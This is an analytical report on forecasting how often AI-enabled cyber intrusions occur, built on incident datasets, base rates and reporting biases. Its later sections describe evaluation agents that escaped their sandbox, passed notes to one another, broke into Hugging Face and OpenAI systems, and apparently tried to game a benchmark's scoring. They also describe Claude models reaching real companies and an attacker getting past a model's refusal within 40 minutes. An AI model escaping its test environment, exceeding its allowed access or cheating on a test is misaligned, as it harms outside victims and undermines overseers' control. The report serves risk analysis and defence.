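# Forecasting how often AI-enabled cyber intrusions will happen

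## What is being forecast, and the ideas it needs

An AI-enabled intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system, or an attempt at it, in which an AI model did part of the work. People who defend, insure or regulate computer networks need to know how many of these to expect in the coming year. They need one figure for all organisations and another for AI developers, the companies that build AI models or host the models and data others build with. The second figure will be much smaller and much harder to estimate, because there are few such companies. Each expected number is an average of the possible numbers of intrusions that year, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be a fraction and it needs a range around it.

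The question became pressing in the autumn of 2026. The FBI's public notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's prescribed term for AI.) The same week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September. The NCSC's head had already warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Martin's *UK faces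 ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). AI developers are also among the victims. OpenAI disclosed that its own AI system had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, which is the first event in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The public dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 177 reported attacks for 2026 by 17 November, compared with 80 for all of 2025. Setting a security budget or an insurance premium requires a number, which descriptions such as "numerous", "marked" and "unprecedented" don't provide.

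### What happens in an intrusion

An intrusion happens in stages. The intruder first has to get in, for example by using a stolen password, exploiting a flaw in software that faces the internet, or tricking an employee with a fraudulent message (phishing). This first foothold seldom gives access to anything valuable, so the intruder looks for more passwords, other machines and accounts with greater powers. The intruder then pursues the goal of the intrusion, which may be to copy data, lock files for ransom, or break something. An intruder may fail or give up at any stage, and a failed attempt still falls under the definition.

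An exploit is a program or method that turns a software flaw into access or control. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, which makes an exploit for it especially valuable. Intruders can succeed without zero-days, although these get most of the attention in discussions of AI and hacking. In 2025, 82 percent of detected intrusions involved no malicious software, and many intrusions succeed with valid passwords that were stolen or leaked, Jiwon Lim notes in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Martin reports that the NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses in the recent AI-driven attacks were new. A forecaster who expected intrusions to rise only once AI found many unknown flaws would therefore have missed this autumn's rise.

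This report forecasts how often intrusions happen rather than how much damage they do. Risk analysts call these frequency and consequence, and assess them separately after identifying the hazard. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) apply that scheme to AI hacking in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. The NCSC also named both in a 2025 assessment, judging that AI would almost certainly raise the "frequency and intensity" of cyber threats. *AI Hacking Incidents* gives each operation one entry. Under such a rule, the 2025–2026 breach of nine Mexican government agencies, which CSIS describes, would count the same as a failed attempt to steal passwords. A year with twice as many intrusions may therefore bring less damage, and a forecaster who wants to estimate losses has to multiply the number of incidents by a cost per incident that varies enormously.

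### How much of the attack the AI runs

The degree of autonomy is how much of an attack the AI ran. *AI Hacking Incidents* sorts its entries into three degrees.

- **The AI assisted a human.** A man has bought a stolen password to a dental clinic's booking system. He asks a chatbot why his script keeps failing, pastes in the corrected version and does everything else himself.
- **The AI ran much of the attack (semi-autonomous).** A gang gives an AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software tools as well as answer questions, the addresses of forty hotels. The agent finds a way into two of them and maps their networks. A gang member then decides which hotel to rob and tells the agent to copy the guest records.
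- **The AI ran the attack on its own.** A woman types one instruction, to collect customer data from any of a thousand small online shops, and goes to bed. The agent picks the shops, gets into three and has the data ready by morning.

Real cases are harder to classify. The degree of autonomy depends on who made the decisions, and the volume of work the AI did is a poor guide to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion and kept humans for the critical decisions. That case is semi-autonomous. The Mexican breach is better described as "assisted" because one operator directed every stage of it, even though AI let him search hundreds of servers.

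Finer scales exist, such as the six levels that *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts from those used for self-driving cars. They range from no tools at all to a system that handles every security task in all conditions without a human. The top level describes a tool's general ability, and in mid-2025 it was an aspiration. In an incident record, "on its own" means only that the AI needed no help in that attack. Tools well short of the top level have produced such attacks. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said there were no known reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world attack from end to end; by mid-November *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 25 attacks that AI had run on its own.

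### How people test and use these models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In hacking, a task might be to find the flaw in a small program. A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which attacks are tried on a simulated computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute builds such ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now solved the institute's hardest range, a network with no deliberately planted way in.

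AISI ran those tests with the models' safeguards off. Safeguards are refusals, filters and access rules that stop a model from helping with attacks, and the public versions have them. The tests therefore measured what the models can do, but not how much help a subscriber could get from the public versions. Safeguards matter far less for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the person running it can remove the safeguards.

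A model also needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a benchmark uses only one of the many set-ups an attacker might choose, and a determined attacker may build a better one. Attackers often don't need to build their own. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, had found 154 open-source scaffolds for offensive work by November. Some began as tools for "red teaming", in which security staff attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

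### From ability to a reported incident

Between a model that can hack and an entry in an incident database lie several things that each have to happen:

1. A model can do the work.
2. Someone has access to the model.
3. That person, or the model itself, attempts an intrusion.
4. The attempt succeeds.
5. Somebody detects it.
6. Investigators recognise that AI took part.
7. Somebody publishes the case.

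A benchmark measures ability, at the top of the list. An incident count includes only cases that reached publication, at the bottom. Most disagreements about how fast the threat is growing come from reading one as if it were the other. (A failed attempt can skip the fourth step and still enter the count, but victims have less reason to investigate a failure, let alone announce it.)

**Access** is what safeguards restrict. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that attackers have access to the relevant abilities, and concedes that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model. In practice, safeguards slow people down. CSIS reports that the operator in the Mexican case needed 40 minutes to get from the model's refusal to a live attack. Other attackers avoid the safeguards altogether. The NCSC attributed the recent growth largely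 to freely available hacking scaffolds combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld general release of its Claude Mythos Preview, which found zero-days in every major operating system. With a model like that, months can pass between the ability existing and attackers getting access to it.

**Attempts** depend on motive. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons attackers adopt a new tool: lower costs, the ability to hit many victims at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of evading defences. Their main example is ChatGPT, which seemed to offer all four but changed little. It could write fluent phishing emails from late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, and another tracker's count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Writing the emails may never have been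 what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allowed that adoption might just be slow, an explanation that looks stronger now than it did in early 2025. Even so, only 14 of Miessler's 154 scaffolds had turned up in real attacks.

An AI model can itself be the attacker. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. How often this happens depends not on criminal motives but on the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to do something it is able to do, and on how often testers and users put it in a position to act. These intrusions matter most for AI developers, who run their own models more than anyone else does.

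**Success** here means the probability that an attempt works. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates this probability, the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, then multiplies them to get the number of successful attacks. An agent that is cheap to run can therefore raise the number of successful intrusions by trying more often, even if it is no better at hacking than the person it replaces. This fits the NCSC's description of the tools in the autumn attacks as fast, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale.

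**Detection** is fairly easy now because the tools are noisy. The NCSC warns that this may not last if later tools prioritize stealth. The published count could then fall while the real number of intrusions rose.

**Recognising the AI** is harder than noticing the break-in. The FBI lists some signs: decisions at high speed, rapid changes to a request that has just failed, and use of newly discovered passwords. These point to an agent at work, but they would not reveal AI help in a case like that of the man with the dental clinic's password, who typed everything himself. Published counts therefore probably miss far more assisted attacks than autonomous ones and overstate the autonomous share. Even when an attack is conspicuous, the AI's role can remain unconfirmed. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with malicious uploads, and researchers linked the campaign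 to OpenAI agents. The AI Incident Database records that OpenAI confirmed use of the platform but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and that RubyGems could not confirm that AI had written the packages.

**Publication** takes time and depends on who stands to gain from it. On 3 November, British officials still said they had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it said began in September. The two statements are not about quite the same thing, but anyone forecasting from the public record in early November would have used information about two months out of date.

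Some invented figures show what the last three steps do to a count. Suppose 1,000 AI-enabled intrusions happen in a year. Victims detect half of them, investigators recognise the AI in a fifth of those, and a third of the recognised cases reach the public:

1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/3 ≈ 33 published incidents.

If investigators learn the signs and recognise the AI twice as often the next year, the published count doubles to about 67, although attackers have done nothing new. A forecaster has to decide early whether to predict the 1,000 or the published 33, and can check only the published figure afterwards.

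### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group over a defined time. That group is called the reference class. Suppose a cyclist wants to estimate the chance that her bicycle will be stolen next year. Thieves took 300 of the 10,000 bicycles in her city last year, a base rate of 3 percent. But she parks at the railway station, where they took 60 of 400, or 15 percent. The station is the better reference class because the bicycles there are more like hers. She could narrow the class further to the rack she uses, which holds twelve bicycles and lost none last year, but twelve bicycles are too few to justify a forecast of zero. Narrowing a reference class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them to learn from.

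Neither AI developers nor organisations as a whole are enough as a reference class on their own. There are too few AI developers to give a reliable rate. Organisations as a whole provide plenty of cases, but most occurred at places quite unlike a company that keeps valuable models and runs thousands of agents.

Using a base rate also means assuming that next year will resemble the last. If thieves have just got hold of a cheap cutter that opens any lock in seconds, the cyclist should expect a risk above 15 percent. How much higher depends on how good the cutter is and how many thieves will own one by the summer. AI is changing hacking in a similar way, so a forecast starts from the rate of past incidents and adjusts it for how much the models' abilities grow and spread.

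## Decide what counts as an incident and count past ones

Estimating a base rate requires a list of past cases, and the most useful public one here is *AI Hacking Incidents*. Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much attackers were really using AI. On 17 November it listed 289 reported attacks: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 so far. He admits that he has missed some attacks and got others wrong. The totals change as he revises the list, and his announcement of it gave 174 for 2026.

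The definition of an incident matters much more than a difference of three in the count, because the same list yields 289, 146 or 92 incidents depending on what the reader counts.

### What the 289 entries are

Each entry is one publicly reported operation in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attacker used AI. The report must come from an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press. Each entry has a grade for how strong the evidence of AI use is.

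- **Confirmed (146 entries).** The company that runs the model, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI. They have evidence such as the company's logs, the attacker's prompts, or malicious software that calls a language model.
- **Strong (110).** A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from what the attacker left behind, such as code that looks machine-written.
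- **Suspected (33).** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or no more than the attacker's own boast.

The grade covers only the AI's part in the attack, not whether the attack succeeded. For example, a 2024 attempt to deceive the password company LastPass with an imitation of its chief executive's voice counts as "confirmed". The grade also doesn't mean that two parties agree. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 come solely from another incident database.

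The list also records how autonomous the AI was. AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a human in the other 197. Miessler groups the first two categories, 92 attacks in total, as cases in which AI did "attack work". None of these 92 were in 2023 or 2024. They made up 13 of the 80 entries in 2025 and 79 of the 177 so far in 2026.

Many of the assisted cases are frauds rather than intrusions, and they use deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. Of the 32 entries for 2023 and 2024, 15 have titles that mention a deepfake, a cloned voice or a swapped face, including all five from 2023. In one, fraudsters staged a fake video call to deceive the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup. A fraud like this takes an organisation's money by fooling a person and needs no access to a computer system. The pattern continued into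 2025. Judging by their titles, 7 of the 14 entries for that January and February are romance scams or impersonations. But a cloned voice can also be a way into a system, as in the 2023 phone-phishing of the software company Retool, so somebody has to read the entries one by one instead of deleting every deepfake.

Other early entries raise different doubts. Eight of the 27 for 2024 record that a named hacking group used ChatGPT, but the group may not have used it to break into anything. In two more, thieves hijacked cloud accounts to get free use of AI models, but may not have used AI to do it. A strict reader could cut the 2024 total from 27 to fewer than ten.

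### How fast the count grew

The figures for 2026 stop at 17 November, the 321st day of the year. To compare them with 2025, scale them up to 365 days:

177 × 365/321 ≈ 201 reports of all kinds

79 × 365/321 ≈ 90 in which AI did attack work

| Entries | 2025 | 2026 to 17 November | 2026 at a full-year rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 80 | 177 | 201 | 2.5 times |
| AI did attack work | 13 | 79 | 90 | 6.9 times |
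| AI only assisted | 67 | 98 | 111 | 1.7 times |

A forecast of the size of next year's list should start from the factor of 2.5, while a forecast of attacks that AI largely runs should start from about 7. Multiplying all 201 reports by 7 would greatly overestimate next year's total, because more than half of them belong to the slow-growing assisted group.

The factor of 7 is also much less certain, because it comes from dividing by a count of only 13. If incidents were independent, we could get a 95 percent range by dividing and multiplying the factor by e^(1.96 × √(1/13 + 1/79)), or about 1.8, which gives roughly 4 to 12. The same calculation for all reports gives 1.9 to 3.3. Real incidents cluster, so both ranges should be wider.

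Scaling up assumes that the last six weeks of the year will resemble the rest, which is probably wrong given what the British and American agencies have said about the autumn. The figures here are uncorrected, but the forecast calculation accounts for this and for cases that surface late.

Changes in reporting probably explain why the table shows attacks run by AI growing sevenfold while chatbot help for human hackers grew only 1.7 times. Miessler can classify an attack only by what its published account describes. By 2026, chatbot help had probably stopped being news, and the people who write such accounts had more reason to look for autonomy and mention it.

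### Operations, victims and attempts

IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that the agents attacked over 1,200 sites and that some of the successful break-ins cost about $50. Depending on what counts as an incident, this is one operation, more than 100 breaches or more than 1,200 attempts, and Miessler's rule counts it as one entry.

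Official figures usually count victims, or the forms that victims file. On 13 November, an attack on a single service of the Japanese company Plaid led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The same report cites a private survey that found 237 breach cases in Japan in all of November, so the survey cannot have counted each of Plaid's customers as a case. American totals also depend on what is counted. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found 5,429 published breach reports for the first half of 2026 but only 1,969 distinct breaches. A breach of Canvas, an education platform that more than 8,000 institutions use, appeared in 15 filings.

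Operations are the best unit for forecasting how often attackers strike, because counting victims would let one attack on a supplier add 2,000 to the total. But an insurer needs to know how many clients will be hit. If agents let each attacker go after more targets, the number of victims will grow faster than the number of operations, and a forecast of operations alone will understate the risk to any one company. The record should therefore include both operations and victims.

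Other trackers define incidents differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could cause harm, so a failed break-in might not count as an incident. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) tracks agents that escape their test environments, misuse passwords or otherwise act without authorisation. Those cases can occur without any human intending an attack, whereas Miessler looks for attackers who used AI. A forecaster has to combine the two lists and remove duplicates to cover everything that meets the definition of an AI-enabled intrusion. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* indexes more than 7,000 disclosures, about 24 times as many as Miessler's list, but it covers every kind of security incident involving AI, so the difference doesn't show how many intrusions he missed.

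### What other sources can see

An AI developer's logs record what an attacker asked a model to do, which no victim can see. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used such logs in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* to study 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most of the activity was preparation for attacks. About 69 percent of the accounts used Anthropic's Claude models to develop tools, chiefly malicious software, and only 6.5 percent used them to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

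Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. Requests for help inside a network became more common, while requests to build tools or write phishing messages became less common. This fits the shift towards attack work in Miessler's list, although the researchers say better detection may explain some of the change.

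However, the study can't supply a base rate, because it counts accounts rather than intrusions, and an account's owner may have broken into dozens of networks or none. The count of 832 also leaves out malicious accounts that lacked enough detail for the researchers to classify. Some of the results also appear in Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely read annual review of breaches, so a forecaster who finds the same pattern in both doesn't have two independent pieces of evidence.

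The group behind the espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90 percent of the work received the highest possible score, 100. Anthropic made the campaign public in November 2025 and attributed it to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The AI Incident Database quotes the company's belief that it was the "first documented case of a cyberattack largely executed without human intervention at scale". Humans set the strategy and directed the final removal of the data, while the AI mapped the networks, exploited flaws, found passwords and chose what to probe next. The attackers got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

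That campaign shows that the volume of news coverage is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The AI Incident Database lists many news articles under this one incident. Some of the headlines describe the campaign as autonomous, while another reads "still required a ton of human work". OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) also gathers several articles on it, and the OECD monitor classes it as an incident because the breaches did real harm. A count of operations should include the campaign once, however many countries it reached or headlines it produced.

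Governments learn of incidents from victims, and Switzerland is the clearest example. On 24 November 2026 the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced the country's first confirmed cases and said that every one known to the agency had succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that two days later the agency's director counted five attacks, four of them successful. Nobody has explained the change. Five cases in a few days, after none before, don't give a usable growth rate or success rate. The hacker with 1,200 targets succeeded only about once in twelve tries. The Swiss success rate is probably so high because some victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that has repelled an attack has little to report.

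Britain has not published a number for its "marked rise", although its NCSC certainly counts incidents. The agency's head said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, gives 830 reports of unauthorised access for the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. According to *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026), there were 212 reports in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, and the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. Subtracting the July to October reports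 from the total of 2,094 since April leaves 514 for April to June, or 5.6 a day. October's rate was 52 a day, about nine times as high.

On AI's role, *Double Trouble* says only that people think AI tools helped with many of the breaches. At the spring rate, 16 days would have brought about 90 reports, so the 830 in October were about 740 more than expected. That excess is four times as many as Miessler found worldwide in ten and a half months. Either his list misses most incidents, or a few attacks on shared suppliers produced hundreds of Japanese reports, or something other than AI drove much of the rise, and all three may be true. The 830 reports should not go into a count of AI-enabled intrusions, but they are a good reason to distrust a forecast that treats the published count as the true number.

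American figures for hacking in general are mixed. Stevenson reports that breach reports fell by 16 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Over the first nine months, the number of organisations named on the sites where ransomware gangs list their victims rose by around 40 percent. These gangs lock or steal data and demand payment, and the organisations they list are mostly victims who refused. Neither series records whether AI was used, and the breach reports end before the autumn. Still, the figures suggest that AI-enabled intrusions can multiply without total intrusions doing the same, as would happen if gangs that used to hack by hand began using AI agents on the same targets.

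### Which way the errors push

Because only a share of intrusions reaches publication, growth in the published count works out as follows:

published growth = true growth × (this year's share ÷ last year's share).

Published counts are too low because some attacks never come to light, but this distorts the growth factor only if the share that comes to light changes. If that share doubled from 2025 to 2026, a published growth factor of 7 would mean that attacks actually grew by a factor of 3.5.

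**Attacks that nobody notices or reports** lower the count, probably by a lot. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. If that were also true of AI cases, which nobody has shown, the real number would be more than six times the reported one. Even a company with its own logs can overlook an intrusion. Waqas (2026), in *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review*, reports that a Claude model had accessed a real system, a case that led to a review of 481 million evaluation transcripts. Measured growth is unaffected as long as detection stays equally poor, but stealthier agents would lower it.

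**Unrecognised AI use** also lowers the count, but investigators are almost certainly getting better at spotting it, which makes growth look faster than it is. The Swiss agency, for example, now passes technical indicators to operators of critical infrastructure. Their progress could reverse, because, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns, attackers could fake the behaviour that defenders use to recognise AI. A victim or journalist may also blame AI for an ordinary break-in, which raises the count. Leaving out the 33 "suspected" entries removes some of these errors.

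**Growing press attention** also inflates the measured growth. More journalists and security firms look for AI attacks each year, and an AI angle gives them a reason to publish cases they would once have ignored. As a rough check, Miessler's total tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the security company CrowdStrike, in a figure quoted by CSIS, recorded an 89 percent increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI. These measure different things, since an adversary who uses AI may not use it in every attack, but we would expect a gap in this direction if part of the tripling came from more people writing about AI attacks.

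**Late reporting** has the opposite effect, because it leaves cases out of the most recent months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out in September and covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so some cases were about nine months old when the public learned of them. The company says these are the most notable and novel cases it found rather than typical misuse, so many ordinary cases may never be reported. Reports of 2025 incidents have had a year longer to come out than reports of 2026 incidents, so comparing the two totals now understates growth.

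**AI developers' loss of visibility** may become the most important bias. A company can log only the models it runs, so it has no record of an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too strict, or if most attacks don't need the best model. The NCSC's account of this autumn describes cheap open models and illegal resellers, which suggests that the move has begun. Attackers can also divide the work among several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of it. The number of cases AI developers publish could then level off or fall while intrusions kept rising.

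Investigators would still have the traces attackers leave behind. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied such traces and concluded that attackers' use of AI is "exploding". These traces can reveal the use of an open-weight model, but they over-represent careless attackers and will more often support a grade of "strong" than "confirmed". A forecaster who counts only confirmed cases will therefore lose track of the trend sooner than one who also counts strong cases.

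Better recognition and greater attention probably inflated the measured growth from 2025 to 2026 more than late reporting and lost visibility reduced it. True growth in attacks that AI largely ran was therefore probably less than sevenfold, though these sources don't show how much less. But the real number of such attacks in 2026 is almost certainly far above 90.

### A minimum definition and a record to keep

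A workable rule for a forecast that somebody can later check is to *count an operation once if it gained, or tried to gain, unauthorised access to a computer system, if an AI model did part of the work, and if the evidence of the AI's part is confirmed or strong*. Forecasters should tally operations in which AI did attack work separately from those in which it only assisted, and should never forecast only the sum. The first tally should be the main one because it contains few of the deepfake frauds and is closer to what tests of hacking ability measure.

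Some borderline cases come up often enough to settle in advance:

- Leave out a deepfake that only persuades someone to send money. Include one that seeks a password or other access.
- Leave out a report that a group uses AI, unless it describes at least one attack.
- Include an AI agent that broke into a system without anyone intending it to, and mark it as such.
- Leave out authorised security tests, unless the AI reached a system outside the test.
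- Leave out the theft of access to an AI model, unless AI helped with the theft.

Each operation then needs a short record. The example is a record of the operation in which the invented gang gave an AI agent the addresses of forty hotels. Its dates and evidence are also invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation | Hotel guest-data thefts, one gang |
| Attack began / victim noticed / case published | 3 March / 20 March / 9 June |
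| Targets tried / entered | 40 / 2 |
| Type of victim | Hotels (not an AI developer) |
| Intended by a human? | Yes |
| Degree of autonomy, with the reason | Semi-autonomous: a gang member chose which hotel to rob |
| Evidence of AI use, with the reason | Confirmed: police recovered the gang's prompts |
| Model and how the gang ran it | Open-weight, on its own server |
| Original source / independent sources | Police statement / none |
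| Entry added / last changed | 10 June / 2 July |

The three dates at the top matter most. Lists often keep only one, so a forecaster can't tell whether a busy month had many attacks or many announcements. How the gang ran the model matters because a rising share of open-weight cases is an early warning that AI developers' logs are missing more attacks. Saving a dated copy of the whole list every month also helps, because Miessler adds old cases as new reports come in. Without earlier copies, nobody can separate growth in the number of attacks from growth in what people know about last year's.

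## List the AI-driven intrusions at AI developers

At least four AI-enabled intrusions at AI developers became public between January and early December 2026, at Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The intrusion at Hugging Face was unintentional, and security researchers looking for weaknesses carried out the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the intrusion at Perplexity was an attempted theft, and it failed. The four cases differ so much that a forecaster has to know the details of each.

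### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

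OpenAI described earlier warnings in a technical report on the incident. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July, OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave notes and another route to the internet.

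On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and passed them to the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, the agents used exposed login details together with previously unknown software flaws to break into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

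Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the improvised message board, and some 700 of those joined the attack. They took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed, as Fortune (2026) reported. A count of operations would include all of this as one entry. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to the same METR report.

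According to METR, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. This is more convincing than OpenAI's (2026) first explanation, that they were after the answers. Within about four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves, so they had little need to steal answers. But many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject a flag obtained by cheating. (OpenAI had apparently never built such a check.) The motive matters for a forecast because it affects who is at risk. An agent that is trying to cheat on a test has a reason to break into companies that hold benchmarks and evaluation code, and many of those are AI developers.

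The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also copied some users' private data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. According to Fortune, a Hugging Face employee noted that whenever the agents issued a destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

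On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The company didn't know which model was responsible, and it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Leading commercial models' safeguards had blocked its requests to analyse the attack, so it used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a new alert, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible for the intrusion.

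For five days, the case looked like a hostile attack by someone unknown. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint when OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI hadn't made the connection, the case would probably still be listed as a crime.

OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents. Besides the takeover of the package server, agents running a different internal model gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's cloud machines on 19 July, using keys that earlier agents had left behind. These episodes meet the minimum definition because the AI reached systems outside the test. The simplest approach is to count one operation with two victims, Hugging Face and OpenAI, since the later agents built on the earlier agents' work. A forecaster could also defend counting June, Hugging Face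 and 19 July separately, for a total of three.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had happened in January, six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

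In every case, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. A third scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

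No victim has published its own account, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic hasn't named the victims, and none is known to be an AI developer, so these four cases count towards the total for all organisations but not the total for AI developers. Unusually, the number of runs is also known. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, although four of the six hit the same company in the same test.

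### Hacktron and Cathedral

In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to get into OpenAI and reach its private code, as part of a programme that invites outsiders to hunt for bugs. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reported their claim that it took less than 72 hours. The follow-up, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, describes it as a break-in at the company, which is the better description for a record of victims. The speed is weak evidence of an attacker's usual chances, because nobody knows how many other bug hunters tried the same thing with AI and failed.

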